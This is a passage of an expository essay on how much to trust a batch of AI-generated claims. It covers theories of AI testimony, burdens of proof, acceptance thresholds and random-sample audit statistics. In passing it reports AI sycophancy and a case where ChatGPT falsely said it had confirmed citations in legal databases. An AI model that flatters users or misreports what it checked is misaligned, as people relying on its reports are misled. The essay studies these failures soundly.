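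Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes setting aside whether AI systems can literally testify and treating them as if they were human testifiers, unless they obviously differ from humans in a way that matters to the question. He takes his test for a good comparison from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The two things must resemble each other in observable ways, those resemblances must produce the feature of interest, and no known difference may undermine the comparison.

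A hospital choosing between two AI systems that read X-rays should compare their past accuracy and look for signs of bias, as it would with two radiologists. Bell finds similar reasoning in the work of Amber Ross, who points out that laypeople often rightly defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. If that is acceptable with a cardiologist, the fact that nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning is not by itself a reason to reject its output.

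Bell's method works less well for the default presumption. Whether AI output deserves that presumption depends on why people do, and the last section suggested that people deserve it largely because of their sincerity and what they stand to lose. Bell lists both among the human features that have no counterpart in AI. By his test, it makes sense to check an AI system's record as we would a person's, but the right to believe a source without a record does not extend to AI. He also says his method is not designed to settle what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief.

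In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Ori Freiman rejected the view that beliefs acquired from a conversational AI rest on testimony, and also the view that they rest on an instrument. Freiman (2024) then introduced "AI-testimony" as a third category in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. By his definition, an output qualifies if it states something that can be true or false, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it strikes the audience much as human speech does.

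Bell objects that the definition may exclude interesting cases. Suppose a student generates several essays with language models and hands in the one she picks. Her professor realizes this but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Because the student chose the text, it may not fit the definition. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony but argues that Freiman's intermediate category is unnecessary. Bell's more important complaint is that a new name does not help anyone decide when to believe the output. Freiman's concept describes the 1,000 claims quite well, but the staff would still have to decide what to do with them.

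### AI systems as instruments

Pritchard remarks that generative AI is in one respect more like a thermometer than a liar. Nobody thinks a thermometer is sincere. When a laboratory buys one, a technician compares it with a reference thermometer at several temperatures and records the differences. If they are all under a tenth of a degree, she has good reason to believe the next reading. If someone drops the thermometer, she has to repeat the comparison.

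On this view, a source starts with no presumption in its favour and has to earn one by passing checks. The staff's audits correspond to the technician's comparisons. Before the first audit, the staff have no more reason to believe the output "The average is 41.7" than a reading from an untested thermometer of unknown make. Most people trust thermometers they have never tested because they rely on the manufacturer's tests. The developer of an AI system can likewise publish test results, which are useful if the tests cover claims like the staff's.

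The comparison has a practical weakness because a language model's accuracy in one case doesn't ensure its accuracy in a similar one. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 40 degrees is almost certainly accurate at 30, because its behaviour changes smoothly with temperature. But Magnus found a good AI answer next to a bad one on nearly the same topic, and Pritchard cites cases in which an AI system described one image correctly and failed on another that looked identical to people. If the staff audit only the claims they find familiar, they may learn little about the rest. Drawing the 60 claims at random helps because the audited and unaudited claims then come from the same mixture of topics and difficulty.

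Magnus also worries that developers keep changing their chatbots, so last month's accuracy may not hold today. This matters less for an existing batch, because later updates do not alter its claims. However, the staff can infer less about the next batch from a good result on this one, particularly if the developer has released a new version in between.

An AI system can give reasons for a claim, whereas a thermometer gives only a number, and defenders of AI testimony may object on that basis. A reader who has followed a valid proof no longer needs to trust its source, whether that source is a person or a machine. But following a proof closely enough to find any mistake is auditing it. If the staff haven't audited a claim, they know at most that some reasons accompany it, and the wrong First Proof submissions also came with reasons.

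### What keeps people reliable, and what could do the same for AI

The instrument view requires either something that keeps an AI system's output accurate or some way of finding out that it is accurate. A system can meet this requirement without everything that makes people trustworthy. We can therefore take each basis for trusting people and ask whether AI systems have it or could have a substitute.

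An AI system does not share its users' interest in the truth. It will not be hurt if a bridge designed with its lemma collapses. The company that sells the system may lose customers who notice errors, so the company has a reason to prevent the errors they are likely to notice. But customers may never notice many of the errors in technical work.

The staff cannot count on an AI system to care about the person who relies on its answer. Faulkner finds this concern in honest people, but nobody has shown that anything in a language model serves the same function. An AI system also lacks the car seller's wish to get rid of a failing gearbox, but it can have a bias with much the same effect. Bell mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to produce answers that please the user. An engineer who asks whether her own design is sound may get a yes for that reason. She can partly guard against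 this by not revealing which answer she hopes for.

TsviBT wants speakers to stake some of their reputation on what they assert. A language model has no social standing to lose, but its users can keep and share a record of its errors as a partial substitute. This record informs hearers but, unlike a person's record, doesn't give the speaker a reason to be careful. The developer can, however, use it to improve the system. Because systems change, the record should include the version that produced each error.

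Sanctions can apply only to people. A court can fine a company and an employer can dismiss an engineer, but Sparrow and Flenady doubt that it makes sense to punish a machine. A person who signs for a batch can take responsibility in the machine's place if she is free to refuse and has time to examine a proper sample. Fear of sanctions can lead human experts to withhold doubtful claims, but it has not filtered such claims out of the 1,000. Developers can train systems to withhold doubtful answers, but TsviBT found in 2025 that language models admitted ignorance much less readily than people do. Only testing can establish whether a newer system is better.

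Fricker lists everyday matters on which a hearer may assume that strangers are right, but there is no such list for AI systems. A system that solves a research problem may make mistakes on a task that looks trivial to a person, so the staff cannot assume that easy-looking claims are correct. They can build their own list by recording error rates for each kind of claim.

**Questioning** works differently with an AI system. The staff can ask it how it obtained a figure as often as they like, and its answer may well expose an error, but that answer is also unaudited output. In a 2023 case Magnus describes, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had cited were real. It replied that it had confirmed this in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting, and a judge later fined the lawyer and a colleague. It is more useful to ask for something the staff can inspect themselves,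 such as the script, the log of opened files, or a page number.

Agreement among ten runs of one language model is weaker evidence than agreement between two surveyors who measure a field separately, because the runs may all make the same mistake. A calculation by a conventional program, or by a person who has not seen the AI system's answer, is better confirmation.

AI systems themselves lack most of the supports for trusting a person's word, though several of these supports have substitutes. Nearly all the substitutes require someone to check something, by testing the system, keeping the record or inspecting the script. People also had to learn which speakers to trust, but they could draw on centuries of experience with one another, while the staff have a new version of a system and a file of 1,000 claims.

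### What each position implies for the 940 claims

Suppose 100 of the 940 unaudited claims are theorems whose proofs have passed the Lean checker. Under Burge's argument about computer proof, the staff may believe those theorems as stated in the code. To extend this right to the other 840 claims, they would have to regard the AI system itself as a rational source. Someone who does so may believe all 840 by default. But if she knows of the First Proof results, she already has an undercutting defeater for any difficult proofs among them, so the default would mainly cover the routine claims.

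Sparrow and Flenady's position implies that the 840 claims shouldn't be used as testimony until somebody vouches for them. The head of research could do this if she had evidence that the system is reliable on claims like these, and a random audit of 60 might provide it. If she vouches for them without such evidence, her staff have someone to blame for an error but no better reason to think the claims are true. TsviBT's argument is more relevant to what happens afterwards. Anyone who passes on a claim should say that an AI system produced it and that nobody has audited it.

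Magnus's survey supports rejecting the absurd claims immediately, but it does not justify accepting the others because they sound expert. On Pritchard's view, the staff would not know that any of the 840 claims is true merely because the system produced it. They might still reasonably accept some of them for work in which a mistake would do little harm, since accepting a claim does not require knowing that it is true.

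Bell would have the staff treat the file like a consultant's report. If the consultant were a stranger with no record, no known employer and nothing to lose, the staff would probably ask for a sample of her work before relying on the rest. Freiman's category fits almost any decision about the file.

The instrument view gives the clearest instructions and seems the best supported. Before the audits, the staff should not rely on claim 417 simply because the system produced it. If the 60 audited claims are drawn at random and turn out well, the staff have reason to place some trust in the rest of that batch, including claim 417. If the staff have no time for audits, they can still use a claim based on someone else's tests, provided those tests covered the same version of the system and the same kind of claim.

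## Who must prove what, and how sure one must be

Suppose a woman sues her neighbour for £500 that she says he borrowed. He denies it, they signed nothing, and nobody saw the money change hands. The judge cannot wait for evidence to turn up, so she needs a rule for deciding without it. The usual rule is that the person who brought the claim loses, so the woman has the burden of proof. This rule decides the case but does not establish whether the neighbour borrowed the money. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, calls the link between burdens of proof and uncertainty a familiar and powerful idea.

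The staff with 940 unaudited claims have a similar problem. They have no evidence about claim 417 in particular, but they must decide whether to use it. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the claim if the staff reject claims until verified, and on whoever doubts it if they accept claims by default.

### Presumptions

People who assert something normally have to support it. According to Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, a presumption reverses this. If the listener doesn't object to it, it stands until somebody gives a good reason to reject it. Walton quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's general form of a presumption: maintain P whenever condition C holds, unless and until there is evidence against P.

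Default acceptance has this form, and its condition C is only that the AI system produced the claim. The staff could choose a stricter condition, such as that the claim belongs to a batch whose random sample passed. The doubter would then bear the burden of proof only after the sample passed.

Rescher also says that a presumption is something "we take through a lack of counterevidence", not something the facts establish. So staff who presume that claim 417 is true shouldn't later cite its presence in their files as evidence for it.

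Walton adds that the listener must have a chance to reject the presumption when the speaker introduces it. If he does not reject it, both are committed to it, and he must let it stand long enough for the speaker to use it in her argument. This seems fair in a conversation, where he hears each statement. But staff who receive 1,000 claims in one file have had no real chance to reject claim 417, and their silence does not mean they considered it.

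An older view, which Walton traces to the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately, is that prevailing opinion should be presumed correct. On this view, if an AI system contradicts a standard textbook, whoever wants to use the new claim has the burden of proof. Alfred Sidgwick, who developed the view, saw that it might be only an appeal to popularity. It also gives little guidance on a new theorem, about which there is no prevailing opinion.

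### Supplying evidence and supplying enough

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes two legal burdens. The production burden is how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default, and the persuasion burden is how strong the evidence must be for the party to win. In most American civil cases, the claimant must show that her claim is more likely than not true, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

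If the woman in the loan case shows that she withdrew £500 on the day in question, she has produced some evidence, but the judge may still think it more likely that she spent the money. A log from one test run is evidence for claim 417, which gives a program's peak memory use, but it may not be enough for every purpose. A person can consistently hold that whoever offers an AI-generated claim must always supply evidence, and that very little evidence is enough when a mistake would be harmless.

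The duty to produce evidence can also pass from one party to the other. Rescher separates the burden of supporting an initial claim from the burden of answering an objection to it. Once the staff have seen the log, an engineer who still doubts the figure should say why. If she points out that the test used a much smaller input than the company's, whoever offered the figure has to answer her.

### The acceptance threshold

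How strong the evidence must be depends on what the staff gain if the claim is true and lose if it is false. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, V the gain from relying on it if it is true, and L the loss from relying on it if it is false. Not using the claim counts as zero. On average, relying on it then brings

pV − (1 − p)L.

This is at least zero when pV ≥ (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(V + L) ≥ L, so the staff should accept the claim when

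p ≥ L/(V + L).

Suppose using a true claim saves one working day, using a false one wastes 20, and the staff think the claim is 98% likely to be true. With V = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952. Since 0.98 is higher, they should use the claim, which saves 0.98 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58 working days on average.

The formula explains why the engineer who was 97% confident in claim 417 could use it to plan a test run but not to order hardware. The required confidence is 33% if a mistake in the test run would waste half a day, and 99% if a mistake in the hardware order would waste 100 days.

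The legal scholar Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials in 1968, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. He proposed that a court should convict when the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for the probability of guilt is 50%, as in civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse, the threshold is about 91%.

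Kaplow criticises lawyers for treating 50% as the natural standard when the two errors rarely do equal harm. He says an examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before granting a licence to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary one. He adds that high stakes alone do not settle the standard, because multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor leaves the balance unchanged. If V rises to 10 and L to 200, the threshold is still 0.952.

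Choosing values for L, V and p is harder than it looks from the formula. If 40 later claims depend on a lemma, L has to include the effort of redoing that work. V is the difference that using a true claim makes, so it is small if the staff could easily get the same result another way. p should reflect how often the source is wrong on similar claims. Kaplow remarks that no doctor would interpret a test without considering how common the disease is. Likewise, an expert who finds a proof convincing on first reading should be less confident in it if half the system's proofs of similar difficulty have failed.

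### When an audit is worth its cost

The staff can also audit a claim before deciding. Suppose the audit costs c and always reveals whether the claim is true. They will use the claim if it is true and drop it if it is false, so on average they get pV − c.

If they would otherwise have used the claim unaudited, the audit saves them the expected loss from error, (1 − p)L. If they would otherwise have left it out, the audit gives them an expected gain of pV. The audit is worthwhile only if it improves on the better of these two choices, so c must be less than both pV and (1 − p)L.

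In the example, pV is 0.98 and (1 − p)L is 0.40, so an audit is worth up to 0.40 working days. The staff's audits take half a day each. They should therefore use this claim without auditing it, even though they expect one such claim in 50 to be false. The policy changes if an error costs more:

| Loss if false (L) | Acceptance threshold | Average result of using the claim unaudited | Most an audit is worth | Best policy if an audit costs 0.5 | Best policy if no audit is possible |
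|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.952 | +0.58 | 0.40 | Use unaudited | Use |
| 40 | 0.976 | +0.18 | 0.80 | Audit first | Use |
| 100 | 0.990 | −1.02 | 0.98 | Audit first | Do not use |

*All rows assume V = 1 and p = 0.98. Gains, losses and costs are in working days.*

When L is 40, the claim passes the acceptance threshold but is still worth auditing. When L is 100, using it unaudited would be a mistake. If the audit then took two days, the staff should leave the claim out, because even if true it would save them only one day.

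An audit is worthwhile when p lies between c/V and 1 − c/L. With V = 1, L = 20 and c = 0.5, the staff should reject claims with p below 0.5, audit those between 0.5 and 0.975, and use those above 0.975 unaudited. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two similar thresholds for medical tests. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. Their calculation also allows for unreliable or risky tests, whereas the one above assumes a perfect audit.

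The staff can afford only 60 audits, so they may have to skip some claims worth auditing. If they consider each claim separately, they should audit those where the benefit most exceeds the cost. But this ignores what they could learn about the rest of the batch by auditing randomly chosen claims.

### The case for putting the burden on the producer

The burden of proof has to fall on people, since sanctions work only on them. The producer is whoever generates claims with an AI system and offers them to others, and the doubter is anyone who hesitates to rely on those claims.

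Refuting a claim takes more work than producing one. Even before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. If editors had to accept every proof they could not refute, they could accept a false one just because they ran out of time to check it.

One reason to have the producer audit his claims is that he needs to audit each claim only once, whereas 30 careful readers of an unaudited claim may each spend half a day on the same work. This is a better argument than the difference in effort, which doesn't by itself show that he should do the audits, because he would need the same 500 working days as anyone else to audit 1,000 claims. Having to do the audits also gives him a reason to offer fewer and better claims. Kaplow centres his analysis on effects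 of this kind, because a burden of proof influences what people do before any dispute arises.

The producer also has the prompts, the logs and the failed attempts. Suppose he had the system analyse a data set in 20 ways and reported only the analysis that found an effect. At the usual 5% significance level, he should expect about one such result by chance, but readers who see only that analysis cannot know about the other 19. Sometimes only the producer can explain an error. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a lawyer who cited nonexistent cases in two briefs. The court ordered her to explain fully how she had drafted them, but she never said where the citations came from, and the court fined her $2,500.

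This is a good reason to make producers disclose their records, but a weaker reason to make them prove every claim. A competent reader can check a complete written proof without knowing how many attempts failed. But she may be unable to check a number computed from private data unless the producer gives her the script and the data.

Errors often harm people who did not make them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that errors in such briefs waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. They may also harm the reputation of judges to whom the briefs attribute invented opinions.

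Suppose the producer gets the whole gain of one working day if a claim is true but bears only 2 of the 20 days lost if it is false. The producer's acceptance threshold is then 2/3, so he gains on average from releasing a claim that is 70% likely to be true, while everyone together loses an average of 5.3 working days.

Making producers pay for damage caused by their false claims could encourage them to check their work without requiring proof in advance, but only if someone finds the error and traces it to them. Producers also may not know how much damage an error would cause, because they cannot tell whether a reader will use a claim to plan a test run or to order hardware. It therefore seems best for the producer to supply the evidence and for each reader to decide whether it is strong enough for their purpose.

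### The case for putting it on the doubter

Requiring an audit of every claim before use would mean discarding a lot of true work. If all 940 unaudited claims have the values in the first example, the company gains about 545 working days on average by using them, compared with none if it discards them. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, concedes in *From ‘trust but verify’ to ‘do not trust until verified’* that checking every AI-generated assertion by hand is unrealistic at scale.

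The cost of proof can also keep some producers out of the market. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, says that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. But it acknowledges a concern that requiring certification before release would favour established companies.

The gain of 545 days depends on each claim being 98% likely to be true. If the right figure is 90%, the company loses about 1,034 days on average by using all 940 claims. So someone has to supply evidence of how likely the claims are to be true before the expected gain is a reason to accept them. A random sample or suitable published tests could provide that evidence without an audit of every claim. The objection is strong against auditing every claim but much weaker against requiring the producer to supply evidence.

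The acceptance threshold does not depend on who or what produced a claim, so the staff should treat two claims with the same p, V and L alike. This partly supports the argument that demanding more of an AI system can look like prejudice, since nobody holds human work to this standard. But p may well differ, and the staff may need more evidence about a new AI system than about a familiar colleague to reach the same probability.

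A proposed rule for American federal courts would apply this idea of equal treatment. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that under Rule 707, anyone who offered machine output without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability requirements for human experts, by showing that the output was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would exempt simple instruments such as thermometers. Critics objected that it might cover routine evidence such as location data, and that paying for technical experts would put poorer litigants at a disadvantage.

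The same judicial committee considered a draft rule for suspected deepfakes that divides the burden between the parties. According to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026), the opponent would first have to make a threshold showing that AI had fabricated the evidence. The party offering the evidence would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. This spares people from answering every unsupported accusation, but it helps only if the opponent can find some sign of fabrication. The committee declined to publish the draft in May 2026, and in June the judiciary sent Rule 707 back for revision.

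### How mathematicians, medical journals and courts assign it

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of 16 researchers published on 2 June, puts the burden on authors. When they use automated techniques in published research, responsibility for the correctness of the arguments and results "remains exclusively with the human authors". So does responsibility for complete and accurate citations. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

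The declaration also recommends that authors disclose the tools they used, give precise references to earlier results, and provide formal proofs where feasible, so that reviewers have less to do. It recommends that mathematical organisations set standards for the particular risks of automated results, for example by requiring a human description of the central argument or a review before submission. These recommendations carry no penalties and don't specify how confident an author must be in a result. An author who follows them may still publish a false theorem, but she cannot blame the AI system for it.

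The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has a similar rule. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added to its recommendations in January 2026, makes humans "ultimately responsible" for reviewing any AI-assisted content and ensuring its accuracy. A researcher who audited 60 claims and published 1,000 would therefore remain answerable for the other 940.

According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors must disclose AI use when they submit a paper, and failure to do so may count as misconduct. They must not cite AI-generated material as a primary source, so if a reviewer questions a number, the author cannot meet the burden of proof by citing the AI output it came from.

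American courts go further and require lawyers to check every authority they cite. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) quotes a federal judge in Brooklyn ruling that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules imposes this duty regardless of how the lawyer found the case. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as saying that lawyers' duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

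The penalties vary. The Brooklyn judge found a violation but imposed no sanction. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she used AI to draft much or all of a brief without verifying it and then was not forthcoming about it. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

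Checking every citation makes sense because looking one up takes perhaps five minutes, or about 0.01 working days. With V = 1 and L = 20, a lookup is worth doing unless the citation is more than 99.95% likely to be correct. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, but still far less time than auditing a difficult proof. The courts' rule is therefore a poor model for technical claims that take days to check and would do little harm if false.

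Even for citations, putting the burden on the producer does not ensure that he does the checking. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner at a law firm used ChatGPT to write part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. After the opposing lawyers discovered an invented case, he argued that it was only one citation out of 58. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places in the brief where the cited cases did not support the firm's description of them. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

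## How to draw a sample and what error rate it rules out

The staff can audit only some of their 1,000 claims. If they choose those claims at random, they can work out how many false claims the whole batch could still plausibly contain. They have to settle several things before they see any results.

### The procedure

1. List every claim in the batch and number it.
2. Write down what will count as an error.
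3. Fix the sample size and the pass rule, which is the largest number of errors at which the staff will still accept the batch.
4. Draw the sample with a random number generator.
5. Audit every claim drawn.
6. Compute the upper bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence.

The result covers only the claims on the list. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on conjectures from recent mathematics papers. It started with 3,030 conjectures that a model had labelled as open, then removed 769 because of the papers they came from and another 337 because a second check found they were not open. Its findings therefore describe only the remaining 1,924. Eigner and colleagues freeze their list before any checking tool runs, so nobody can quietly replace a claim with an easier one.

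Deciding what counts as an error can be hard. Eigner and colleagues ran their tools on the claim that the largest value of *xe*^(−*x*), for *x* from zero upwards, is 0.37. The exact value is 1/*e*, or about 0.368, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded figure. Jenne and colleagues found that models sometimes refuted a conjecture with a trivial case, such as a graph with a single vertex, which may contradict the conjecture as written although its authors never meant to include it. If the staff leave such questions until after the audit, they will be tempted to choose whichever answer keeps the sample free of errors.

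The calculations below assume that every possible set of 60 claims is equally likely to be selected. Jenne and colleagues instead chose 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample. This suited their purpose, but it made a paper's only conjecture more likely to be chosen than one of ten in another paper. The staff also should not draw whole reports and audit everything in them, since errors may cluster in a few reports.

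If a sampled claim turns out to be too hard to audit, the staff must not replace it with an easier one, because the sample would then represent only the easy claims. Counting the hard claim as an error is the cautious choice. A false claim still counts as an error after someone corrects it.

### The upper bound after a clean sample

Suppose a share *p* of a very large batch is false. A randomly drawn claim is then true with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such claims are all true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper bound is the error rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

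(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If 60 audits find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. A higher error rate is still possible, but it would produce 60 audits with no errors less than one time in 20.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*, or 5% for 60 audits. This figure is always slightly higher than the one from the exact formula, so the rule is slightly conservative. Halving the bound takes about twice as many audits.

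The formula is slightly inaccurate for a batch of 1,000 because it assumes that removing one claim leaves the error rate of the rest unchanged. If *D* of the 1,000 claims are false, the first claim drawn is true with probability (1,000 − *D*)/1,000. If it is true, the second is true with probability (999 − *D*)/999, and so on. The product of the 60 fractions is the probability that all 60 audited claims are true, which is 5.1% when *D* is 47 and 4.8% when *D* is 48. So 60 clean audits rule out 48 or more false claims at 95% confidence, but up to 47 could remain among the 940 unaudited claims.

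| Clean audits | Working days | Upper bound from the formula | Rule of three | Most false claims in the batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25.9% | 30% | 257 |
| 60 | 30 | 4.9% | 5% | 47 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.0% | 3% | 28 |
| 258 | 129 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 9 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4 |

*The last column uses the exact calculation for a batch of 1,000.*

To rule out ten or more false claims with 95% confidence, the staff need 258 clean audits, which would take 129 working days. With only 257, a batch containing ten false claims would still have just over a 5% chance of producing a clean sample.

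The number of audits matters much more than the share of the batch they cover. Sixty clean audits give a bound of about 4.9% for a batch of 100,000 claims too. A rule such as "audit 6% of every batch" would therefore give very different bounds for batches of different sizes. In a batch of 100, it requires six audits, and if all six are clean, up to 38 claims could still be false. In a batch of 100,000, it requires 6,000 audits, which could lower the bound to 0.05%.

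### When the sample contains errors

If the staff find one error, the upper bound is the error rate at which a sample would contain at most one error only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05.

The first term is the probability of no errors. The second is the probability of exactly one, which could be in any of the *n* claims. For 60 audited claims, the solution is 7.7%, which is over 50% higher than the limit when no errors are found. A second error adds a third term and raises the bound to 10.1%. In the batch of 1,000, the exact limits are 74 false claims after one error and 99 after two, including those the staff have found.

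To keep the bound at 5%, the staff would need 59 audits with no errors, 93 with one or 124 with two. Staff who find one error in 60 audits cannot simply audit 33 more and claim the 5% bound if those contain no errors, because this gives a bad batch a second chance to pass. A large batch with an error rate of exactly 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing the first 60 audits without an error. It has a further 2.7% chance of showing one error and then passing the extra 33, for a total of 7.3%. To extend a sample safely, the staff need a rule that allows for the extension from the start.

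### Choosing a plan

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a method in 1929 for choosing sampling plans for manufactured goods. The simplest plan has two numbers, the sample size *n* and the permitted number of errors *c*. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains *c* errors or fewer.

A plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability that the plan accepts a batch at each possible error rate. An ideal plan would accept every batch below the tolerable error rate and reject every batch above it, but only a complete audit can do that.

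Suppose the staff regard a batch with ten false claims as good and a batch with 50 as bad. With the acceptance threshold of 0.952 from the earlier example, any error rate above 4.8% is too high. They compare their plan of 60 audits with no errors allowed to a plan of 120 audits with two errors allowed.

| False claims in the batch of 1,000 | Chance of acceptance: 60 audits, no errors allowed | Chance of acceptance: 120 audits, two errors allowed |
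|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 99% |
| 10 | 54% | 89% |
| 20 | 29% | 56% |
| 50 | 4% | 5% |

The consumer's risk, which is the probability of accepting a bad batch, is about the same under both plans, at 4% or 5%. The producer's risk, which is the probability of rejecting a good batch, differs much more. The smaller plan rejects a batch with only ten false claims 46% of the time, while the larger plan rejects it 11% of the time. Under the smaller plan, a supplier's claims therefore have to be almost perfect to pass reliably.

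In Dodge and Romig's scheme, inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones, so the best plan is the one that requires the fewest inspections on average. If the staff did this with a batch containing ten false claims, the smaller plan would require 60 audits plus a 46% chance of another 940, or about 495 on average. The larger would require 120 plus an 11% chance of another 880, or about 215. The larger sample saves work because it sends fewer good batches to a full audit. This argument doesn't apply if the staff return rejected batches to the producer, but then the producer has to deal with the good batches among them.

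### Sampling by group

The staff can also divide the batch into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. When one group has many more errors than the others, this reduces the work needed to estimate the overall error rate.

Suppose 30% of 100 theorems are false and 1% of the other 900 claims are, which makes 3.9% overall. If the staff draw 60 claims from the whole batch, the standard error of their estimate, a measure of how far it typically falls from the truth, is √(0.039 × 0.961/60), or 2.5 percentage points. They could instead audit 20 theorems and 40 other claims, and weight the two error rates by the size of each group. The standard error is then

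√(0.1² × 0.3 × 0.7/20 + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99/40),

or 1.7 points. Without groups, they would need about 123 audits to be as precise. The saving comes from spending more audits where the outcomes vary most, so the staff need some idea beforehand of which group that is. Results from an earlier batch might tell them.

Separate samples also let the staff accept the numbers and reject the theorems, but each group's bound then rests on fewer audits. If all 60 audits are clean, the 20 theorem audits set a limit of 12 false theorems among the 100, and the 40 other audits set a limit of 63 false claims among the other 900. Those limits add up to 75, compared with 47 for one sample of 60 from the whole batch. Dividing the batch is therefore a poor choice if the staff expect hardly any errors and will treat all the claims alike.

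### Stopping early

Under a plan that permits no errors, the staff can reject the batch as soon as they find one. If 10% of the claims are false, finding one takes about ten audits on average, or five working days instead of 30. Accepting a batch still takes the full 30 days, because they must finish all 60 audits.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that can also accept a batch early. After each audit, the inspector calculates how likely the results so far would be if the batch were good and how likely they would be if it were bad. The inspector stops when one probability is much higher than the other.

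Suppose the good error rate is 1% and the bad one is 5%, with a producer's risk of 10% and a consumer's risk of 5%. Each true claim multiplies the likelihood ratio of a bad batch to a good one by 0.95/0.99, and each false claim multiplies it by 5. The staff accept the batch once the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90 and reject it once it reaches 0.95/0.10. They therefore accept after 71 clean audits, and each error adds about 39 more clean audits to that requirement. They reject after two errors in the first 25 audits or three in the first 65.

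The sequential method takes about 96 audits on average if the error rate is 1% and about 48 if it is 5%, according to Wald's approximations. The fixed plan with similar risks takes 120 unless the staff stop early after a third error. The sequential method suits slow, expensive audits that one person does one at a time. It saves less time if 20 people audit at once, because most of the work is already under way when the first results arrive. Some batches need many more audits than average, so the staff may want to set a maximum in advance.

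### Checking suspicious claims

Eigner and colleagues propose that people focus on claims that look doubtful. In their framework, several tools first test each claim independently. A person then reviews any claim that has two possible readings, that the tools disagree on, or whose results were inconclusive or negative. Claims that different kinds of tool have proved need less attention.

Auditing the claims that the tools flag will usually find more errors than auditing a random sample. Suppose the tools flag 100 of 1,000 claims, and 20 of the flagged claims and 18 of the other 900 are false. Auditing 60 claims at random would find about two errors, while auditing 60 flagged claims would find about 12. If the aim is to remove false claims before someone uses them, auditing flagged claims is better.

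But those 12 errors give no error rate for the other 900 claims. Finding 12 errors in 60 claims does not mean that 20% of the batch is false, as the true figure is 3.8%. Finding no errors among the flagged claims would be reassuring about the whole batch if flagged claims were certain to be at least as error-prone as the rest. The staff cannot count on this. Eigner and colleagues warn that a claim which every tool misreads in the same way will look clean, and they call their method "a proposal for triage, not a guarantee".

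The staff could do some of both, auditing 30 flagged claims and 30 drawn at random from the other 900. In the example, they would find about six errors among the flagged claims. If the random 30 were all true, up to 84 of the 900 could still be false. That is a weak limit, but auditing 60 flagged claims would have set no limit on the number of false claims among the 900.

### First Proof: ten problems at a time

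Published results often come from samples much smaller than 60. First Proof, the test described earlier in which AI systems tried to prove unpublished mathematical results, used ten problems in each of its main rounds. Its organisers fixed the problems in advance, which prevents a developer from reporting only the ones its system solved.

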